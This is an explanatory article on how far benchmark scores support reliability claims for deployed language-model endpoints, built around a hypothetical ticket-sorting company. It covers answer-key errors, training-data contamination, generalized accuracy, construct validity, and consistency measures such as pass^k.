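# Benchmark testing and guaranteed reliability certification for deployed machine-learning models

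## What it means to call a deployed model reliable

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers. Developers run a machine-learning model on the questions and publish the share it gets right as a score, which buyers and policymakers use to compare models. Reliability certification is a separate practice with a longer history. In aviation, for example, manufacturers have to show before a system enters service that it will rarely fail, and the target for catastrophic failures is fewer than one per billion flight hours, according to Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Companies that deploy language models mostly have to rely on benchmark scores, but they need to know how often the model will fail on future requests.

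A hypothetical company uses a language model to sort incoming support tickets into queues, such as billing or technical faults. To keep the example simple, the model gives each ticket one answer, which is either right or wrong. To measure the model's accuracy, the company drew 1,000 tickets at random from live traffic, had its staff label each one with the right queue, and compared the labels with the model's choices. The model sorted 940 of the tickets correctly.

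### The endpoint and its configuration

An endpoint is the address through which users reach a deployed system. The company's help-desk software sends the text of a ticket to that address and gets back the name of a queue. The system behind the address includes the model, the prompt that lists the queues, the settings that control how random the model's choice of words is, any tools the model can call (such as a lookup of the customer's account), and the serving software that runs the model on the provider's machines. The exact combination of these is the configuration, which can change without any change to the address.

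Endpoints that serve the same model can behave differently. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) measured 19 endpoints serving gpt-oss-120B, which scored between 73.8 and 78.6 out of 100 on a composite of nine benchmarks. The six endpoints that ran the model in a coarser number format, which providers often sell under names like "Turbo" or "Fast", averaged 5.5 points lower on a set of mathematics problems.

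A gap of similar size appears between the API (programming interface) and chat versions of the same company's products. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the API, where testers usually run benchmarks, and through the public chat page. Across seven systems and nine benchmarks, the API answers scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. Some of the gap may come from a difference between models, because providers do not disclose exactly which version answers on the chat page and Wang and colleagues had to match versions approximately. That uncertainty is also a reason to test a model through the interface one will actually use.

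A model's answers can also depend on the state of the server. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) describes an experiment on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in which changing only the batch size (the number of requests the server processes together) changed the top-ranked next token (a word or piece of a word) on 1.0% of prompts. On most of those prompts, the two leading candidates were nearly tied. Many servers also store work from earlier requests and reuse it. According to *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), a score from such a server depends partly on what it handled before, and single answers can flip between right and wrong while the average shows no detectable change. The ticket company's score could therefore stay at 94% while a different set of tickets is missorted.

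Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) say in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim needs measured results for the exact configuration that will go into service. If someone edits the prompt or swaps the model, the earlier results may no longer apply, and the operator has to record the change and retest whatever it affects. The 940 correct tickets are evidence about one configuration.

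### Failure rates and samples

The deployment distribution is the probability distribution of the requests that the endpoint will receive in use. For the ticket sorter it covers how often a ticket concerns a refund, how often it arrives in Spanish, how often it is one angry line with no details. Reliability engineers know it as the operational profile. The failure rate is the probability that a request drawn from a stated distribution gets an unacceptable result. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the textbook construction, which amounts to a weighted sum over all possible requests x:

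failure rate = Σ (probability that x arrives) × (probability that the system fails on x)

In the textbook case, the program is deterministic, so the second factor is always 0 or 1. A language model may answer the same ticket differently on different runs, so the factor can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

A system's failure rate therefore depends on how it is used. Zhao cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If those scores carried over to real use, a customer whose requests resembled the first set nine times out of ten and the second set otherwise would see about 87% correct answers, while a customer using the same model with the opposite mix would see about 59%.

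Calculating a program's failure rate from its known bugs requires knowing how often users run into them. Edward Adams found in 1984 that about a third of the faults in nine large IBM software products each caused a failure, on average, about once in 5,000 years of running. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

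Nobody can list next month's tickets in advance, so the company has to sample. Random sampling gives every ticket in the traffic a known probability of selection, which in this case is equal for all tickets. A folder of tickets that customers complained about would make the endpoint look far worse than it is. Random samples still vary by chance, so the 6% failure rate among the 1,000 tickets is an estimate. The true rate may be somewhat higher or lower.

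The confidence level describes how often the method of estimation errs. Suppose the company computes an upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. If it repeated the calculation many times with fresh samples, the limit would fall below the true rate in at most 5% of the repetitions. This is easy to confuse with the endpoint being 95% correct, which is unrelated. Zhao gives the example of an invented support service that may go live only if the 95% upper limit on serious failures is below 2.5%. The estimated rate is 1.8%, but the upper limit is 2.9%, so the evidence does not support going live. It also does not prove that the true rate is above 2.5%.

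All of this assumes something about how the sample relates to the future. The simplest assumption is that tickets are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. It fails if, for example, an outage produces 200 nearly identical tickets in an hour, since they carry much less information than 200 unrelated ones. Some methods need only a weaker assumption, exchangeability, which holds when shuffling the labelled examples and future requests together would not change their joint probability. Cards dealt from a well-shuffled deck are exchangeable because every order is equally likely, but they are not independent, because each card dealt changes the odds for the rest. Tickets from before and after a product launch are probably not exchangeable, because a sudden run of questions about the new product would show which tickets came later.

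### The engineering definition of reliability

Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), an entry in the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines the term as the "ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given interval, under given conditions". The interval can be measured in calendar time, operating cycles or distance run. SEBoK's *Reliability (glossary)*, from a reference work on systems engineering, defines reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function under stated conditions, without failure, for a given period. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that NIST, the US standards agency, uses the IEC wording in its framework for managing AI risk.

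Reliability depends heavily on the period it covers. If the ticket endpoint's true failure rate is exactly 6% and failures are independent, it has a 94% chance of sorting the next ticket correctly, about a 54% chance (0.94¹⁰) of sorting all of the next ten correctly, and about a 0.2% chance for all of the next hundred. Whether "94% reliable" is a fair description depends on whether the company cares about single tickets or unbroken runs.

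Pan and colleagues say that any reliability claim about an AI system must have three things. The first is a definition of failure, which for them includes both wrong results and right results reached in an unacceptable way, such as through an unauthorized action or a breach of privacy. Defining failure for the ticket sorter requires some decisions that the count of 940 left out. One is whether the endpoint fails when it replies "unsure" and hands the ticket to a person. Pan and colleagues would count a justified handover as reliable behaviour, while Zhao asks only that the claim state in advance whether handing over is acceptable. Another is how to score a ticket that fits two queues, or one that the staff mislabelled. Some of the 60 failures and some of the 940 successes may be errors in the labels.

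A claim also needs an operating envelope, which sets out the intended users, their inputs, the tools the system relies on and how far conditions may drift. The company might limit its claim to English tickets from existing customers and the current list of queues. Finally, the claim needs documented evidence, which for Pan and colleagues means testing before deployment, and monitoring and incident analysis afterwards. The evidence counts only while the conditions under which it was collected stay materially the same. The 1,000 labelled tickets would be part of that record if the company also kept the date, the configuration and the labelling rules.

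Rabanser and colleagues doubt that this scheme can yet apply to AI agents, systems that act on their own over many steps with web pages, databases and other software. An agent may reach a correct result by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. It may also encounter pages and tools that nobody listed at design time, so there is no fixed distribution of requests over which to compute a failure rate. Its environment also keeps changing. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure separate aspects of behaviour, such as consistency between runs, as a step towards a formal definition. Zhao holds that the classical concepts still apply to language models and that only the modelling gets harder, but he leaves full agents to later work, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. It hardly affects the ticket sorter, which receives one kind of request and returns one of a few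 answers. It would matter more for an assistant that could read the ticket, search the web and issue a refund.

### Three meanings of "guarantee"

In its strictest sense, a guarantee is a proof that a system meets a mathematical specification for every possible input. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes building AI systems around such proofs. It adds a world model, which is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, and the proof then holds relative to that description. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that formal verification gives certainty for all cases within a model but is only as good as the model. For the ticket endpoint, an engineer could prove that every output is the name of an existing queue, because a few lines of ordinary code can reject anything else. But nobody can prove that it is always the right queue, because there is no mathematical rule for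 where a muddled complaint belongs.

A probability bound allows failures but limits how often they happen. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation workshop, describes such guarantees as more feasible for complex systems and notes that statistical sampling can check them. It also states that testing cannot provide formal guarantees. The two statements are compatible because what a test can establish depends on how the tester chose the cases. Results on hand-picked cases apply only to those cases, whereas a random sample from the deployment distribution supports a bound on the rest, as long as the sampling assumptions hold. Guaranteed coverage is also a probabilistic guarantee. The endpoint returns a short list of candidate queues, and the guarantee concerns how often that list contains a correct one.

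An institution can also guarantee something by bearing the cost when it goes wrong. Rabanser and colleagues recount the case of an Air Canada customer who bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral after the airline's chatbot told him that he could claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the refund and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument, held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay damages. The tribunal imposed this liability on Air Canada, which had never offered a warranty on its chatbot, whereas a supplier that promises refunds in a service contract accepts liability voluntarily. In both cases the customer learns who will pay for an error but not how often errors occur. Certification could cover both, as in the scheme in *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), where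 an authority sets an acceptable failure probability and the developer has to verify that the system meets it.

*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), which makes a similar division into logical, statistical and procedural guarantees, rejects any single scale for ranking them, including one that puts proof at the top. A proof of a narrow property is not stronger than a statistical bound on a broad one. The proof that every ticket goes to some existing queue, for example, would still hold if the endpoint sent every ticket to billing. A perfectly sound checker may also achieve its zero error rate by rejecting nearly everything.

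### Two scores of 94%

Suppose the developer of the company's model advertises a score of 94% on a public benchmark for sorting text into categories. The company got the same figure from its own traffic, using the configuration that serves it and marking the results against its own queues. The benchmark's creators chose the public questions and the answer key, and the developer chose the prompt and the settings. Such choices can change a score considerably, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that they often differ from those in deployed products.

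Zhao allows that a public benchmark score can contribute to the company's reliability assessment when the benchmark's scope and sampling match the intended use, or when a justified argument connects the two. The company may need such an argument. NIST's *New Report*, on statistical models for AI evaluation, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy across the wider population of similar questions, and the company's tickets may belong to neither group. Some benchmark papers explicitly limit what their results show. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) presents its test suite as one input to a deployment decision, not as certification that a configuration is safe or ready for production.

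The company's own sample is much better evidence, but it does not settle the question either. The Princeton comment observes that 90% accuracy may be enough for a system whose work a person checks but too low for one that runs unattended. Sixty errors in 1,000 may be acceptable if support staff can redirect a misplaced ticket in a few seconds, but intolerable if a report of a stolen account can sit unread in the wrong queue for a week. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) makes the general point that a score supports only the response it records, while the decision to deploy may depend on something else.

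The company therefore needs to know whether the public score of 94% justifies letting the endpoint sort tickets unattended. If it doesn't, the company needs to know what evidence could justify doing so, up to what failure rate, and for how long.

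## What a benchmark score does and does not support

Before the ticket company can conclude from the developer's 94% that the endpoint will sort tickets reliably on its own, four statements have to hold:

1. The answer key is right.
2. Neither the questions nor close copies of them were in the model's training data.
3. The questions resemble the tickets that will arrive.
4. The score measures what the decision to deploy depends on.

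The company also has to deploy the same configuration that the developer tested, and a model can average 94% yet answer the same ticket differently from one run to the next. The statements on the list concern the benchmark itself. Any one of them can be false while the others are true, so each needs its own evidence.

### Errors in the answer key

Suppose 5 of every 100 entries in the answer key are wrong. A model that scores 94% could have answered 99 of 100 questions correctly, if it got all five miskeyed questions right and lost the marks for them. It could also have answered only 89 correctly, if its answers matched all five wrong entries. Its real failure rate on these questions is therefore between 1% and 11%. A few wrong entries hardly matter when the best model scores 50%, but at 94% they are about as numerous as the failures the company wants to count.

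Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, searched for such errors in fifteen popular benchmarks, sampling the larger ones. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question on which at least one model disagreed with the key. They corrected wrong keys and removed questions with no clear answer, such as a word problem that has ten cattle stalls at the start and twenty at the end. This method misses bad questions on which all the models agree with the key, so the true number of errors may be higher.

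The table gives average error rates for the 24 tested models before and after the cleaning. Each rate is the average number of errors per model divided by the number of questions.

| Benchmark | Questions before | Error rate before | Questions after | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (short arithmetic problems) | 300 | 6.3% | 273 | 1.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 300 | 3.4% | 274 | 1.9% |
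| Worst affected of three reading-comprehension sets | 250 | 22.5% | 164 | 6.0% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 8.3% | 195 | 7.7% |

About three quarters of the apparent failures on SVAMP were faults in the benchmark, while nearly all of those on Winograd were real model errors. Nobody could have seen this difference from the original scores. Even after the benchmarks were cleaned, models still failed some easy questions. In one Winograd item, someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it" gets full of ink. Most of the models chose the wrong answer when asked whether "it" was the pen or the coffee.

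These were the leading models of January 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. The newer models have little room left to improve on older benchmarks. *MATH 500*, a results page for a set of mathematics problems from the testing company Vals AI, lists Gemini 3 Pro at 96.4%, Grok 4 at 96.2% and GPT 5 at 96.0% as of January 2026. Vals AI no longer runs new models on the set because scores have saturated. Vendrow and colleagues write that developers normally drop a benchmark once scores reach 90–95% and attribute the remaining errors to bad labels. This is sensible for comparing frontier models, but testing usually stops too early for someone who needs to know whether a model fails on 4% or 0.4% of simple requests.

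An answer key can also be a program. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real open-source software projects. A model reads a bug report and writes a fix, which must pass a set of tests. Epoch AI, a research organization, once estimated that 5–10% of the problems were flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these problems, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests require details that the bug report never mentions. One set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails. Other tests check for repairs to bugs that the report leaves out.

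OpenAI chose to audit problems that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of the 138 audited problems is 82, so at least 16% of the full 500 are flawed, which is well above Epoch AI's range.

OpenAI advised developers to move to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that one too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and retracts the advice. In eight months, the pass rate of frontier models on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten points of that 80.3% must have come from broken ones. Some of those passes may come from lax tests that accept incomplete fixes. A model can also pass an unfair test if it has seen the expected fix beforehand.

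### Questions seen in training

OpenAI first suspected that its own models had seen SWE-bench Verified problems in training when GPT-5.2 solved 31 that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them requires a new parameter called edit_only, which the problem description does not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning identified roughly which release of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. Each of them reproduced details of the human-written fix for some problems, in places word for word.

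This shows that the models had been exposed to some of the material, but not how much that exposure raised their scores. Measuring that requires comparing the same model with and without the exposure. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) makes this comparison with 2,048 new programming tasks. Each task offers four possible values to insert in a program, and the right one depends on an arbitrary fact that nobody could work out from the task. Singh trained one copy of each model on the facts for half of the tasks and a second copy on the facts for the rest, so only one copy was trained on the fact for any given task.

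The unexposed copies scored about 25%, the score expected from guessing. Exposure added between 3.2 and 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. Rewording the tasks barely changed the gain, and rearranging the underlying tables or functions still left a gain of 2.8 to 5.6 points. Singh used only two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, and tasks where ability doesn't help without the hidden fact. The gain also varied too much between pairings of model and language to use as a standard deduction from scores on other benchmarks.

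Developers try to remove test questions from training data, mostly by searching for long stretches of matching text. This misses equivalent exercises that are worded differently. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for these "semantic duplicates" in the public training data of the model Olmo 3. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the programming-contest site CodeForces. They also tried filtering methods published by several developers, the best of which removed 6.5% of the duplicates on CodeForces and far fewer on MBPP.

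Spiesberger and colleagues then trained models on duplicates of half the questions in a benchmark and tested them on both halves. On MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, accuracy rose by about 20 points on each half. When duplicates made up only 4 in every 10,000 training items, the rate they estimated for real training data, accuracy on the half with no duplicates in training still rose by 10–11 points. Results on a related set of detective puzzles did not improve, although Olmo 3 was close to guessing on those anyway. MuSR itself had no duplicates in the data they searched, so the experiment shows what contamination at a realistic rate can do, not that any published MuSR score is 10 points too high. The result weakens the common safeguard of publishing half of a benchmark and keeping the other half secret, because training on duplicates of the published half may also raise scores on the secret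 half.

Benchmarks can also lose value without any copying. When researchers keep whichever techniques score best on a popular benchmark, the techniques gradually come to fit its questions, as Bean, Kearns and colleagues point out in *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks.

New questions are the obvious remedy for memorization, and some evidence suggests they work. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) presents FLAME, a system that writes new problems from source material. To check for memorization, the researchers removed a wrong option from multiple-choice questions and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to supply it. A model is unlikely to know the option's exact wording unless it has seen the question. All three models succeeded much less often on the new problems than on established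 benchmarks.

A stricter approach is to withhold the test data from model developers altogether, as NIST does in Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme it launched in July 2026. As PYMNTS reports in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, researchers can contribute a dataset and have NIST run leading models on it, and developers can submit models voluntarily. The first tests cover models that handle both images and text, on tasks from quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. NIST cautions against expecting good performance across real-world applications from a good result on so few tasks.

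The ticket company's own sample has the same protection with little effort. If the model's training ended before the 1,000 tickets arrived, the tickets cannot have been in its training data.

### The wider population of questions

Even with a perfect key and unseen questions, the 94% describes one set of questions. What it can tell us about others depends on NIST's distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, which Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the agency's report AI 800-3, put in mathematical terms. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model answers question i correctly. For a benchmark of n questions,

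benchmark accuracy = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

generalized accuracy = the expected value of p for a question drawn from the wider population of similar questions

An evaluator can estimate both in the same way, by running the model m times on every question and averaging the results. The two estimates may be the same number, but they carry different amounts of uncertainty. For benchmark accuracy, the only source of uncertainty is the randomness of the model's answers, and enough repeated runs will remove it. For generalized accuracy there is also luck in which questions ended up in the benchmark. If the questions are a random sample from the population, then

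variance of the estimate = (variance of p between questions) / n + (average variance between runs on one question) / (n × m)

More runs reduce only the second term. To reduce the first, the evaluator needs more questions.

Suppose the public benchmark has 200 questions, and the model always gets the same 188 right and the same 12 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 94%, but its generalized accuracy is uncertain because it might get 8 or 17 wrong on another 200 questions of the same kind. The 95% confidence interval for its generalized accuracy is about 91% to 97%.

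Keller and colleagues compared methods of calculating these intervals using the results of 22 leading models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages). Evaluators commonly divide the standard deviation of the question scores by √n. According to NIST's summary, the resulting interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For such a pair, a buyer would have no firm grounds for expecting the model that did better on these questions to do better on the next set.

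The report recommends a technique from other fields, the generalized linear mixed model. It assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends on the model's ability and the question's difficulty, and that the difficulties are draws from a common distribution. These extra assumptions, some of which can be checked against the data, make the intervals for generalized accuracy narrower. On GPQA-Diamond, the estimated difficulties bore little relation to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned. If the same is true of support tickets, the company's staff cannot rely on their own judgment of which tickets are easy.

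The company's tickets belong to this wider population only if they are like the benchmark's questions, and no statistical analysis of the benchmark results can establish that they are. The interval from 91% to 97% could be correct even if the endpoint sorts only 80% of real tickets correctly.

Even that population is usually hard to identify, because few benchmark creators draw their questions from it at random. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used at least some random sampling, while 12.3% relied entirely on data that happened to be available. They give the example of questions taken from AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. These questions use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so they are a poor guide to how a model handles awkward numbers.

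Failures can also be concentrated in one kind of request. Vendrow and colleagues noticed that some models made mistakes when asked which of two events happened second, and wrote more questions in that form. Three models, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small, gave the first event instead more than 85% of the time. If a general reading test had only one or two such questions, these errors would barely affect a model's score. But a company that used one of those models to put the events in insurance claims in order would have encountered them frequently.

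### What the score measures

"Construct validity" is psychologists' term for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review papers that introduced benchmarks at leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences up to 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

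The review covers what benchmark creators did and reported, so a benchmark that lacks an argument for its validity may still be good. Bean and colleagues, for example, consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics. They object to reading its scores as evidence of general logical reasoning, and they suspect that contamination has helped raise the scores over time.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight with saturated or unreliable scores, and compared how the rest ranked the models. Two benchmarks that both measure reasoning should rank the models similarly, and a benchmark of something else should rank them less similarly. Capability benchmarks did not show this difference. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks, for example, agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as well as with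 one another. For some safety concepts, including bias and the refusal of harmful requests, even benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models differently.

When Desai and colleagues tried to predict how closely two benchmarks would agree, a shared scoring format (multiple choice, exact matching of a written answer, or grading by an LLM judge) had about twice the weight of a shared concept. When they only separated benchmarks with an LLM judge from all the others, shared concepts no longer predicted agreement.

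They also found individual benchmarks that seem to measure something other than what they are labeled as measuring. One question in BBQ, a test of social bias, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text does not tell us. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reads carelessly. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ matched rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than they matched rankings on other bias benchmarks.

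Desai and colleagues warn against reading too much into weak agreement, since a concept like bias may have several parts that don't always occur together. Strong agreement between capability benchmarks may also reflect a general ability that helps models on all of them. In that case, even a badly named benchmark can help buyers pick out the stronger models. But a ranking does not give a failure rate, and the best of 53 models might still missort one ticket in ten.

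### What the decision depends on

SWE-bench Verified records whether a fix passes tests, not whether a software project's maintainers would accept it into their code. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 fixes written by AI agents and 47 written by people, without knowing which were which.

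The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests, some because they were badly written, some because they broke other code, and some because they did not solve the problem. Maintainers' judgements vary, and these four accepted only 68% of the human fixes, all of which the projects had already accepted. METR, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, adjusted the scores for this and still found acceptance rates averaging 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores. The newest models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had one attempt each and could not respond to comments as a human programmer would. METR therefore does not conclude that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. It accepts that benchmarks are useful for comparing models, but it rejects the idea that a 60% score means a model can resolve 60% of real issues.

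OpenAI's audit found tests that reject good fixes, and METR found tests that accept unusable ones. The first error lowers the score and the second raises it, by amounts that probably vary between models, so no fixed correction can turn the score into an acceptance rate.

*Deployment-complete benchmarking*, by Mansouri and Arai, gives an exact condition for when a score settles a decision. Let E(s) be the evidence that a benchmark records about a system s, and let D(s) be the right action for that system, such as deploying it or not. The evidence settles the decision if there is a rule φ that gives the right action for every system under consideration:

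D(s) = φ(E(s)) for every s

A rule for acting on evidence can be right about every system exactly when the same action is right for all systems with the same evidence. Suppose a company will deploy an endpoint only if it missorts fewer than 3% of tickets. Two endpoints both score 94% on the public benchmark, but one missorts 2% of tickets and the other 12%. Any rule based only on the public score must treat them alike, so it is wrong about one of them.

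Mansouri and Arai call a group of systems with identical evidence a fibre, and call it mixed when its members need different actions. A single mixed fibre is enough to refute the claim that the score determines the decision. Further analysis of the score cannot change this, because any statistic T computed only from the evidence, so that T = h(E), is the same for every system in the fibre. The company needs new information, such as results on its own tickets, to tell the two endpoints apart.

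Mansouri and Arai illustrate the point with artificial data. Each candidate is a list of eight numbers, and the benchmark records four weighted sums of those numbers, only three of which are independent. The deployment decision depends on a different weighted sum. They put intervals around their predictions with conformal prediction, a method that uses labelled examples to make the intervals wide enough to contain the true value about 95% of the time. The intervals contained the true value 94.98% of the time for the quantities the benchmark measured, but only 10.07% of the time for the deployment quantity.

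The cause is a part of the deployment sum that no combination of the benchmark's sums can reproduce. Let g be the size of that part, and R the furthest that a candidate can vary along it without changing any benchmark result. The error in the deployment prediction then has the limit

|Y − ŷ| ≤ δ + R × g

where Y is the true deployment value, ŷ is the prediction from the benchmark, and δ is the largest error in predicting the benchmark results. A better model reduces δ but leaves R × g as it was. With δ set to zero, the share of candidates for which the evidence settled the decision fell from 100% when g was 0 to 45.4% when g was 1. Intervals that included the R × g term covered the deployment value 94.91% of the time. Intervals calibrated directly on labelled deployment values reached 94.42%.

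Mansouri and Arai also replayed decisions on two real datasets. One of them, Tox21, contains results of laboratory toxicity tests on chemical compounds. Seven of the tests served as the benchmark, and another, SR-p53, served as the deployment question. An audit put the mixed share at 97.9%, but this overstates the problem because a single dissenting compound makes a group mixed. Following the majority in each group gave the wrong answer for only 1.19% of new compounds. That low error rate, in turn, overstates how useful the seven tests are, because one SR-p53 result is much more common than the other. In the audit, the best rule based on the seven tests made 85% as many errors as giving every compound the more common result.

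A more cautious rule decided on a compound only if at least 50 earlier compounds with the same seven results all had the same SR-p53 result, and sent every other compound for the SR-p53 test. The error rate fell to 0.027%. But the rule decided only 0.66% of the compounds without the test, so nearly all the improvement came from testing the rest. Testing this many compounds is worthwhile only if a test costs less than 1.18% of what a wrong decision costs.

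In JARVIS, a collection of data on materials, the benchmark evidence was a model's prediction of a material's formation energy, and the deployment question was whether the material's band gap, an electronic property, exceeded a threshold. Following the majority was wrong for 20.3% of materials. The cautious rule settled 2.46% of cases, sent the others for measurement and ended with 0.128% wrong. The measurements are worthwhile as long as each costs less than about a fifth of what a wrong decision costs. The replay also affected the choice of model, because in all 50 divisions of the data the model with the smallest formation-energy error was different from the one that performed best under the cautious rule.

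In a further test on 187 of the materials, adding a second calculation of the band gap, which had a correlation of 0.98 with the target, settled 72.0% of new cases, with 0.54% wrong. Adding a measurement resembling formation energy instead settled 15.1%, with 3.69% wrong. The band gap calculation was unsurprisingly more useful, since it was nearly a copy of the target, but procedures designed to pick the most uncertain measurement, or the one closest to the benchmark, picked the one resembling formation energy.

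None of this work involved language models. The condition D = φ(E) is logical, so it applies to the ticket sorter as much as to a chemical compound, but the measured losses do not predict how much the ticket company would lose. Mansouri and Arai chose how much of the artificial deployment sum lay outside the benchmark, and with a different choice the 10.07% could have been close to 95%. Sorting public texts and sorting tickets are also more alike than formation energy and band gap, which are separate physical properties. Since model rankings on capability benchmarks tend to agree, the ticket company may well lose less than the JARVIS replay suggests. METR's study is better evidence about language models, and its gap of 24 points is still large, though it comes from three software projects.

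The condition is also stricter than most companies need. The company could accept a rule that is occasionally wrong if its mistakes do little harm, and Mansouri and Arai provide a version of the condition that allows a stated amount of loss. To use that version, the company would have to know roughly how much the endpoints in a group can differ on its own tickets. It cannot learn this from the public score.

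Public benchmarks still have a place in the company's decision. They are cheap to run because software, often an LLM judge, marks the answers, and they give every model the same test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes such automated evaluations as increasingly central to how organizations compare AI capabilities. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces the agency's draft guidance AI 800-2, states that they cannot serve every evaluation purpose but may be particularly useful to organizations short of time, expertise or resources. NIST (2026) has since proposed a framework for questions about a particular use, TEVV-Athlon, which adapts the assessment to the application and its real-world outcomes.

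If the company has twenty models to choose from, it can reasonably use public scores to reduce them to three. Labelling 1,000 tickets and running all twenty models on them would be wasteful if a dozen are plainly too weak. If the company wrongly eliminates a model at this stage, it loses a good candidate but does not put a bad endpoint into service. Before letting one of the remaining three sort tickets unattended, however, the company needs results on its own tickets, marked against its own queues.

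## What average accuracy hides: consistency and severity

Suppose the ticket company is choosing between endpoints A and B, each of which sorts 90% of its tickets correctly. Endpoint A missorts every ticket in Spanish, a tenth of the traffic, and sorts the rest correctly. Endpoint B has a 10% chance of missorting each ticket, whatever it contains. If the company ran 1,000 different tickets through each endpoint once, it would count about 100 errors from each.

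Endpoints A and B differ when the same ticket arrives repeatedly, for example because eight customers forward the same outage notice. For a ticket picked at random, endpoint A has a 90% chance of sorting all eight copies correctly. Endpoint B has a 43% chance (0.9⁸), assuming its errors are independent.

Endpoint A is easier to guard, as long as someone notices the pattern in its errors. The company can send Spanish tickets to a person and let A sort the rest without errors. No rule based on ticket text would catch B's errors. Running every ticket through B three times and taking the majority answer would cut the failure rate to about 2.8%, at three times the cost. But voting helps only if the errors are independent and the system doesn't act until the vote is over, which is hard to arrange for an agent that issues refunds as it works. If A's failing tickets had nothing visible in common,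 A would be harder to guard than B, because repeated runs would produce the same wrong queue and wouldn't reveal the error.

### Repeated success: pass@k and pass^k

Two measures capture this difference. For a task on which a system succeeds with probability p, and k independent attempts,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds

pass^k = pᵏ, the chance that all the attempts succeed

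The evaluator calculates the measure for each task, then averages over the tasks. Endpoint A scores 90% on both measures for any k. Endpoint B scores almost 100% on pass@8 and 43% on pass^8. The order matters, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. Averaging accuracy first and then raising it to the eighth power would give 43% for both endpoints, which is wrong for A.

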